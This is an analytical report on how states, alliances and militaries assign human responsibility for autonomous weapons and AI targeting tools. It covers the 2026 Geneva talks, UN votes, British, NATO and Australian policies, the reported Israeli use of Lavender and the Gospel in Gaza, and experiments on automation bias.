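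Roth is therefore right that the text lost substance, and probably right about two of the countries he holds responsible. But the drafts do not fully support his account of the provision on targets. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include a duty to review targets, and Roth writes elsewhere in the column that the talks ignored AI that finds targets for conventional weapons.

Another of Roth's complaints, that the report covers war but not repression, is better supported. Human Rights Watch confirms that the scope shrank from all international law to international humanitarian law. Roth's example is the 2011 uprising in Egypt, when President Hosni Mubarak fell after the army made clear that it would not fire on protesters, whereas armed robots would have fired if ordered to.

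Some of the most important limits were gone before the final week. Drafts from May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The Red Cross illustrates the reason for this restriction with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, and becomes a protected civilian object again when it returns to its route. A machine that has learned to attack the bus may not detect that change. The July draft no longer included the "by nature" restriction, and it did not ban weapons that target people.

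### What Russia, India and the others want

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that there is no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. The delegate agreed that human control is an important part of complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

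On this view, Russia can call the launch of the drone "human control", and nobody has an agreed standard for disputing it. Russia also insists that the convention is the best place to discuss the subject and that using other forums would be counterproductive. The convention is attractive to Russia because it can block any decision made there, and its conduct over the agenda in November suggests that it values the veto at least as much as the discussion. Russia also has an immediate military interest in autonomous weapons. Roth reports that Russian and Ukrainian troops are both experimenting with fully autonomous ones, because these do not rely on a link that can be jammed.

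India is more willing to develop common standards but wants to do so slowly. Its ambassador called the expert group's elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked for enough time to keep deliberating. India does not want rules that hinder legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and it opposes parallel sets of rules in different forums. The ambassador also said that states live in "different security realities". India did not name its neighbours, but it has fought wars with both China and Pakistan, and it would be reluctant to give up a weapon that either might keep.

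India also proposed that members discuss how each of them puts the guiding principles and the new elements into practice at home. The United States similarly suggested a voluntary exchange on how states carry out their legal duties when using these weapons. Either discussion would let other governments ask about China's weapon reviews and the missing update to the American directive.

The same disagreements appear in votes at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In 2024, 161 states, including the United States, voted for the resolution in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2025, after the change of administration in Washington, support fell to 156 states, and the United States and Israel joined the three opponents.

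| State | Voted against in 2024? | Voted against in 2025? | Position in the Geneva talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | Prefers non-binding guidelines; wants to clarify how existing law applies |
| China | No | No | Wants rules to develop within the convention, by consensus |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Sees no need for new restrictions; each state should choose its form of control |
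| India | No | No | Wants more deliberation and no obstacles to legitimate research |
| Israel | No | Yes | Opposes binding rules |
| Britain | No | No | Wants a next step with broad support, within the convention |

A state marked "no" in the table did not vote against, but it may have abstained rather than voted in favor. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes. The Red Cross, which reported that total, described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument but did not list how individual states voted.

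The General Assembly has voted separately on military AI in general, including software that only advises. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against that resolution in 2024, and the United States also opposed it in 2025. The US change of position is more significant than Russia's continued opposition, because in 2023 the State Department had asked other countries to accept common practices for military AI.

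### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments came to the Review Conference with very different timetables. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States, according to WGCU, proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. By September, 76 states had spoken in favour of negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them were members of the convention, more than half of its membership, which would have been enough if the convention decided by majority.

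The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that delegates spent hours that night arguing over a few words, and that some formal meetings earlier in the week were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

The members agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) explains that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The members did not promise to accept such a recommendation. Treaty supporters got a shorter timetable than the American one, and the group's task is now to write an instrument instead of discussing what might go into one. But the United States and Russia can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

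Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said further delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

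The diplomat's view seems the most accurate. Agreeing to keep talking was the least the conference could produce, and a 2028 deadline is some improvement on the earlier open-ended talks. But the members have postponed the decision that divides them, and each will still have a veto when they return to it.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as states did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. South Africa, which favours a treaty, advised against it in September because a process without the main military powers could deepen divisions. The choice depends largely on whether states hope to restrain those powers directly or to set a standard that those powers may follow later. WGCU notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced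 its stockpile without joining the ban. The ban's influence weakened when states expected to need the weapon. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 five European members that feared Russia decided to leave the convention.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the law of war already forbids the worst uses of autonomous weapons. If a commander cannot limit a drone's effects to military targets, using it is an indiscriminate attack. A commander who could have checked for tractors and did not has breached the duty of precaution. Prosecutors would not need a new treaty to charge a commander who deliberately sent the drone against farmers.

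They also object on practical grounds that a ban might rule out a weapon that protects civilians better than the alternative. A missile that recognises a particular warship may be less dangerous to a nearby ferry than an older one that turns towards the largest ship it detects. Russia and the United States have both made arguments of this kind. Published test results would make these arguments more persuasive, but a machine may not always be worse than a frightened soldier.

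Existing law is much less clear about the steps before an attack. It requires "feasible" precautions but does not specify how reliable the drone's software must be, how long the drone may search by itself or how well its operator must understand it. Austria argued that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. A state can then approve a weapon with a high error rate, express regret for the mistakes and still claim that it complied. In September the experts deleted words such as "predictability" and "reliability", which would have given critics specific properties to measure.

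The states that deleted these words can reply that new words can bring new obligations, and that judges may later read more into "explainability" than the states that agreed to it intended. Turkey said repeatedly that the text must not expand what the law requires of it. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is sufficient. If the law does not already require a commander to foresee what a weapon will do, it has a gap, and if it does, it is hard to see why states should object to writing that the weapon must be predictable.

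A treaty could also go beyond clarification and ban some weapons. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For example, a person with raised hands may be surrendering, shielding their face or signalling to someone else. To tell which, a soldier relies on context that a sensor may miss. A ban would apply without anyone having to prove after each death that the commander had known about this weakness.

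Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, goes further and argues that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human being lives or dies (Common Dreams, *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*). Better sensors would address the Red Cross's worry about surrender but not this moral objection. States that rely on existing law have no similar answer to it, because that law regulates the effects of an attack and was written for human attackers.

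Governments may be able to combine binding rules on autonomous weapons with political commitments. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard criticises the debate for being stuck on whether to write a binding treaty. Switzerland has said it would accept such a combination. For example, a protocol could ban autonomous attacks on people and limit other targets to objects that are military by nature. A separate handbook could set out tests and training, which armed forces could update more easily.

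The case for at least those two prohibitions is strong. They are simple enough for an operator to remember, and they would still allow missile defence and most anti-ship weapons. But states that have so far refused to consent would have to agree, and the prohibitions would not cover software that proposes targets to people. Fighting a war need not rule out support for a protocol. Ukraine was among the states that backed or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), although its troops are testing such weapons.

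### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* Humans, within a responsible chain of command. The Geneva texts name no post or rank, and they leave each state to divide responsibility among the people who design, approve and use a weapon.

2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* Exercise control and judgment, directly or indirectly. Setting a weapon's target type, area and time limit may be enough. The person does not have to approve each target.

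3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2026 elements bind anyone in law. Politically they reach further than any other commitment on autonomous weapons, because Russia, India and Israel accepted them along with the United States, China and Britain. They do not cover separate targeting software.

4. *Who checks?* Nobody at present. The exchanges that India and the United States proposed would be voluntary, and a state could choose which weapons to talk about.

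5. *What follows a breach?* The texts provide no penalty. If an attack also breaks the law of war, the ordinary consequences for states and individuals apply, but a state that merely ignored the agreed elements would face only criticism from the other members, in a forum where it could veto any formal response.

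## Britain, NATO and other US allies

Britain has published detailed rules on who is responsible for military AI, a question that the Geneva texts leave to each state. The rules also cover software that only gives advice. Britain expects to fight beside American forces, often with American software, so a British officer may be held responsible for a target that an ally's system proposed.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

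The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time, or may only set its operating limits beforehand. For example, the ministry says a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than any sailor could react.

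The ministry also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It uses "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon without context-appropriate human involvement, and it decides for itself what involvement is appropriate. Like the Pentagon, Britain could therefore still approve a missile that finds an enemy warship by itself, because a commander would have set the missile's limits beforehand.

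British defence officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Britain's published 2022 policy contains no such requirement. The officials may mean an internal rule or what British forces do in practice. If it is only a practice, they could change it without amending the policy, and the public might not notice.

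The policy is more demanding about responsibility. It forbids using any AI system without clear lines of responsibility and accountability. It also tells the "duty holder", who manages activities that could endanger life, not to accept a system unless satisfied that they have enough control over it for the risks involved. This gives a named person a reason to refuse a system before anyone uses it.

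### Who has to sign

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence followed with detailed instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. It lists examples of the software it covers, including programs that recognise objects in surveillance images and tools that help commanders develop plans. The list does not name software that nominates targets, but such software would be hard to exclude. In Scharf and Bazzy's imagined strike, the program that labelled a shelter as a weapons store would have had to meet these rules, but the American directive probably would not have applied to it.

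JSP 936 requires several people to put their names to a system or provide evidence about it:

- *The project's leaders* must state, for every agreed use, where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. They have to re-examine this if the use changes.
- *Senior officials* must approve the riskier projects. A "severe" or "critical" ethical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. A "major" risk goes to a defence-wide committee, and smaller ones stay within the organisation concerned.
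- *A Responsible AI Senior Officer* in each main organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must make sure that its AI projects have proper oversight. When software moves from developers to a fighting force, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.
- *The organisation's executive board* must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of "AI ethical assurance", backed by evidence that somebody could audit.

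After a strike on the shelter, an investigator could ask for these records, which should show whether anyone had approved the software for use in crowded neighbourhoods and who had accepted the risk. The Pentagon's AI principles do not require anyone to record how people share responsibility.

The approval system has a weakness, though, because the level of approval depends on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A team that trusts its analysts to catch the software's mistakes can therefore give the project a lower risk rating and avoid sending it to senior officials. If automation bias leads the analysts to accept whatever the software marks, that rating is too low.

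The rules on checking a target are also less strict than the rules on paperwork. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An expert *should* carry out extra checks when AI supports an important or risky decision, and somebody *should* identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator. Together, these steps would come close to an independent check of the target. An officer who skipped both would not have broken a compulsory rule in JSP 936, but might still have breached the legal duty of precaution.

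The UK Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as an "ideal end state", partly because many of the tools for carrying it out did not yet exist. A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation as being at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had nominated senior officers for responsible AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. According to the report, these officers are not responsible for assuring individual systems or for deploying them in operations, so the Army's senior officer would not be the person who answers for the shelter.

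This account came from the ministry itself, whereas an outside audit found the gaps at the Pentagon. People outside the ministry also cannot easily repeat its risk ratings. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool developed with the ministry's own laboratory, notes that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public. The ministry promised to review the rules at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

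### Does Burnham's call cover weapons?

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants governments to agree on four safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.

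The announcement does not mention weapons or the armed forces. Burnham mainly worried about AI that builds better AI without human direction. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI *development*. His safeguards could affect military software indirectly. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the American targeting system Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, in the war with Iran. Independent tests of such a model might reveal faults that matter for targeting, but they would not require an officer to check a target.

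If Burnham did mean his principle to cover weapons, it would be stricter than British policy. Nobody can step in between two shots from a ship's gun that fires faster than people react. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, used the older formula around the same time in answer to a question in Parliament. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that he promised "context-appropriate human involvement" and said that people must keep responsibility and accountability for decisions on force. His answer is better evidence of the rule for British forces than the prime minister's speech.

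### NATO's principle

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, and the alliance kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, as The Cove quotes it, AI requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility shall apply". The wording on judgment and care matches the Pentagon's 2020 principle almost word for word. The quoted text does not specify which human is responsible.

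NATO members have committed to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows the alliance's principles at each stage of its life. The commitment is political, and NATO would not penalise a member that did nothing. Each government decides how to put the principles into its own orders, and Britain regards JSP 936 as closely aligned with them.

A shared software test would make the principle more useful. When the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A Dutch or Polish officer could use a good certificate to check the conditions in which an American model had passed its tests. NATO has a practical need for such a certificate because it bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for its operational headquarters, where officers from many countries work together.

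In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how Britain was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. The government's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions a UN resolution, the summits on responsible military AI and work with NATO allies, none of which creates a binding rule.

### France, Australia and Japan

France places responsibility on military command. In 2021 its defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command, but accepted partially autonomous ones that remain under a commander's control. The committee only advises the defence minister, though French diplomats have made the same distinction in Geneva.

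Australia comes closest to naming a responsible person. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable official, the "Accountable Officer", to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. The role passes to a different official as a system moves from purchase into service, and officials must document each transfer. An Accountable Officer who delegates a task remains accountable for it. The policy states that it implements Australia's commitments under the 2023 declaration and the first two summit texts.

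The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are "capability managers, capability sponsors or design authorities", people who acquire equipment or are responsible for its design. They do not include the commander who orders a strike, who is accountable under a more general clause that makes every defence official answerable for his or her own contribution. Two people could therefore be accountable for the same strike, one for supplying the software and the other for relying on it, and the policy does not specify how to divide the blame.

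Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. They require developers to make human responsibility clear, and they exclude fully autonomous lethal weapons. Because the guidelines deal with development, they contain more guidance for engineers than for the officers who later use the equipment.

### A coalition strike

In The Cove's scenario, the Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide on a partner's target. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to "their standard or ours". After the legal officer answers, the commander asks the partner's intelligence staff an improvised question. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

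Suppose instead that the partner is the United States and the building is a shelter. Every person involved remains under his or her own country's rules:

| Person | Rules that apply | What the person answers for | How answerability can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers and buyers | Pentagon AI principles | Testing the model and documenting its limits | They never saw this target, and Australia may never have seen their test results |
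| American intelligence staff | American law and orders | The file on the building | They only recommended the strike |
| Australian Accountable Officer | The policy of March 2026 | Accepting the software's risks and choosing how people control it | There may be no such officer if Australia never acquired the software |
| Australian legal officer | Australian law | Sound advice | He had thirty seconds and did not make the decision |
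| Australian commander | Australian law and rules of engagement | Approving the strike | The commander could not examine how the model reached its result |

An Australian who approves an attack is accountable under Australian law, so Australia's standard legally applies even if a partner military uses a different one. However, The Cove observes that in practice Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into its AI tool, because Australia has published no procedure for this situation.

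The Australian commander is also the person most exposed to prosecution, because Australia has joined the International Criminal Court and the United States has not. A commander who honestly believed the label would probably not be guilty of a war crime, but Australia could still be responsible for failing to take precautions. The United States could share that responsibility if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful attack, which would be hard to show if its staff had also made an honest mistake. An Australian investigator would need the model's records to find out what went wrong, but Americans would hold them and they would probably be secret.

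The model's confidence score of 0.94 is less reassuring than it seems. The building was one of seven targets on a list. If the score meant a 94 per cent chance of being right, and the other six had the same score and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 35 per cent. The commander also doesn't know whether the score measures the chance that the building is a weapons store or only how closely it resembles stores in the training data.

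A British officer in the same position would have a clearer rule. JSP 936 expressly covers allies' AI, including its outputs. Before British forces use an ally's AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, acting through local staff, must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. The hardest questions about the model should therefore be answered before the ninety seconds begin. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The Responsible AI Senior Officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy.

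A British official probably could not carry out that check on an American model. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) warns that Britain depends on American technology without assured access to the most advanced models or to information about their risks. In September 2026 Burnham announced a new partnership with the United States on military AI. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reports that a British task force will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. That office's responsible AI team had filled only three of its ten posts. The allies would help the officer using the software more if they also agreed to exchange its error rates and test conditions.

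The Cove proposes several procedures a unit could try without waiting for such an agreement. Staff would flag any recommendation that came from a partner or from a recently updated model. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would work through five questions, starting with whether the unit can identify the target as lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI. This question is the most valuable because it would expose a false label that both countries had accepted. If the answer is no, a short deadline is a reason to let the target go, unless waiting would put people in immediate danger. These are one contributor's suggestions, not Australian orders.

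NATO has an older safeguard for disagreements about targets. In its air campaigns, countries that contribute aircraft have each appointed a "red card holder", who can refuse a target on the country's behalf. This lets countries keep their own standards within a coalition, but another ally may still bomb the target, and the red card holder needs enough information to know when to object.

### Stricter, or only worded differently?

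The allied standards are hardly stricter than the American one on the central question of what a person must do before an attack. "Context-appropriate human involvement" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" both allow a commander to set a weapon's limits and let it find the target. Neither phrase requires a human in the loop, and a ministry decides what is appropriate. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings".

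Britain and Australia go further than the United States on software that proposes targets. The Pentagon's principles cover such software, but Britain and Australia also call for records of who accepted its risks and who was accountable at each stage. Britain, France, Australia and Japan also have firmer legal obligations, because all four have joined the International Criminal Court and Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons. The United States has joined neither.

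The American directive is stricter in one important respect, because most new autonomous weapons must go to three senior officials however risky the developers think they are, while a British project goes to the most senior level only if its risk rating is high enough. JSP 936 gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", meaning physical attack, but how far up those projects go still depends on their rating.

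These differences could shrink. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax their limits, and the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine expects AI to initiate actions while people monitor it. An article in War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human, before they fully integrate the software. That seems right for coalitions in particular, since officers making urgent decisions won't have time to negotiate a common standard.

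### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* Australia requires an identifiable Accountable Officer, and Britain requires a record of who is ultimately responsible for each use of a system. France looks to the military command, Japan asks developers to make responsibility clear, and NATO's principle names nobody. In a coalition strike, the officer who approves the target answers to his or her own country.

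2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* Comply with the law of war and exercise whatever involvement or control the ministry considers appropriate. None of the published rules requires a person to approve every attack. Britain recommends an expert check on AI that supports risky decisions but does not compel it.

3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* The British and Australian rules bind each country's own defence organisation, and both cover decision-support software. Australia's signals intelligence agency follows a separate framework. NATO's principles bind members only politically.

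4. *Who checks?* In Britain, mostly the ministry, through its senior officers and yearly statements. It also has an ethics panel with outside members, but the panel only advises and had no part in the 2022 policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The Australian Department of Defence lists several outside bodies, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General. No ally has a right to inspect another's targeting software under these rules.

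5. *What follows a breach?* British officials must stop using a system that causes severe harm or behaves outside acceptable limits until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Individuals may face military discipline or, for a war crime, prosecution. All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If nobody records the deaths at the shelter, nobody will go looking for the officer who accepted the risk.

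## AI-generated target lists in Gaza, and experiments on human checking

Most of the public evidence on how officers check AI-proposed targets in a real war comes from Gaza. In the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used a tool called Lavender to find people and one called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to find buildings. Israel's stated commitment is stricter than those of the United States, Britain or China, because a person must approve every target these tools suggest. Officers who did this work say that an approval could take 20 seconds early in the war.

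### From a score to a strike

The fullest account of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. By their account, a name led to a strike in five steps:

1. *Score.* Lavender gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise such a score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.
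2. *Cut-off.* Officers decided how high a score made someone a target. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
3. *Check.* An officer spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to make sure that it belonged to a man, because the groups' military wings have no women.
4. *Location.* A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when the man came home.
5. *Attack.* Officers estimated how many civilians were in the house and chose a bomb. Sometimes the aircraft came hours later, when the man had left again.

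Waiting for a man to come home makes him easier to find, but his family is likely to be there too.

The Gospel suggests places to target instead of people. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the system's sources include drone footage, intercepted messages and data on people's movements. Suggestions that an analyst approves go into a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, puts the Gospel's output at up to 100 targets a day, whereas analysts used to find about 50 a year. At that rate, the military needed either far more people to check the targets or a much quicker check.

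### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published an official reply in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) denies that either tool selects targets by itself and denies using the tools to attack unlawfully. It describes the Gospel as software that suggests places for an analyst to examine, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to attack, after weighing the civilian harm expected from that strike.

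A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, likewise called Lavender a database meant to aid human analysis. But Space War points out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of presumed members is in effect a list of potential targets.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts overlap. In both, software does an initial analysis of the data and a person gives final approval. They differ on how much analysis took place in between.

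| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Israel used both tools, and people approved the targets | The military and the unnamed officers | Established |
| Lavender scored people and listed up to 37,000 of them | The officers | Anonymous testimony; the military denies that it is a list of confirmed fighters to attack |
| An approval took about 20 seconds | The officers | Disputed; the military has published no records of review times |
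| About one name in ten was wrong | The officers, citing an internal check of a sample | Anonymous testimony; no published test |
| Software launched attacks without a person | Neither side | Unsupported |

### What later reporting added

In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation (reprinted in the NZ Herald), people familiar with Lavender said the Israeli military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from the system, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any confirmation. The military replied that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

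The New York Times reported the same month that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but said they complied with the law.

In a 2023 talk that the Guardian later found, a colonel in charge of AI at Unit 8200 described software that started from known militants and found other people who resembled them. He did not name Lavender, and he insisted that people made the decisions. But his talk shows that Israel had software that predicted who was a militant, beyond organising what analysts already knew.

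*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing the Post's investigation, it argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be true, because a commander who accepts less confirmation also leaves the officer less to check.

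Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and so risked leading soldiers to break the laws of war. Outsiders have not been able to measure how often the tools are wrong. The military has not given them access, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona. IEMed adds that a high threshold for listing someone as a target reduces the risk of mistaking civilians for fighters, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well. People choose that threshold, so they are responsible for its effects on the whole list.

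The number of deaths cannot show how well officers checked targets. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data from May 2025 as showing that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed were civilians. That calculation compares the number of fighters Israeli intelligence had listed as dead with the total death toll, so it counts any fighter missing from the list as a civilian. It also does not separate strikes that relied on Lavender or the Gospel from other strikes.

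### Did approval satisfy Israel's own rule?

The IDF's rules require an analyst to examine the basis for a Gospel suggestion independently, and they do not allow a person to be targeted solely because he is listed in Lavender. An officer who confirms only that a name belongs to a man has not checked whether the man is a fighter. If that was the whole check, Lavender was in practice the sole basis for the target, and the approval broke the IDF's rule even though a human gave it. If analysts had already compared the name with other intelligence, the 20 seconds may have been the final step of a proper review.

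The first possibility seems more likely for many strikes in the early weeks. Officers interviewed by Abraham said the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence, and the Post's sources also described weaker confirmation. The IDF mostly answers by citing its procedures, which show what analysts should have done. But the critical witnesses are anonymous, and an officer at one stage may not know how carefully colleagues worked at another. Records of how long each officer had a file open, and which sources he read, would settle much of the dispute.

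The reported error rate also affects the officers' legal position. According to Abraham, the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake, though the military did not attack everyone listed. If an officer knows that one name in ten is wrong and can check a name but does not, the officer has probably breached the duty of precaution. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a way to correct the model while using it.

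The IDF's statement describes safeguards but mentions no inquiry into how analysts used the tools and no discipline for misusing them. The military has punished officers for other mistaken strikes. After its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. In its published findings, it blamed misidentification and breaches of procedure, not AI. In that case a foreign charity knew who had died and governments demanded answers, but a family in Gaza may never learn that software put a relative on a target list.

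The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers and, according to the newspaper's sources, used them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the services the next month because its terms prohibit mass surveillance. The company did not examine whether officers had checked their targets.

### Do people check an AI system's advice?

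Automation bias would explain what the officers described. Estimates of its strength vary widely between experiments, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether participants could check the answer themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. In one condition, participants received no recommendation.

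Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make an analyst too ready to trust it, but the study did not test this by assigning people to a course. It also provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

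Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers changed to match it, compared with 18.2 per cent of the civilians' answers. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

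West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference. But the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the civilians, so the study cannot show that the teaching was the cause. The cadets were also students, not officers choosing targets in a war.

The researchers also found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as civilians did. The figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

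Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched videos of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some a wrong label and some none. The labels made no significant difference either way, even for the 27 cadets whose videos were blurred.

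An oddly shaped camera misled the cadets far more than the labels did. When the video was clearer, the label was wrong and the man wore a uniform, the researchers' model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle and a 32 per cent chance if he held the camera. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels, especially in the blurred videos. The cadets could also look at the object themselves, which an officer reading a score cannot do.

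Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had much less information. They saw eight images, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

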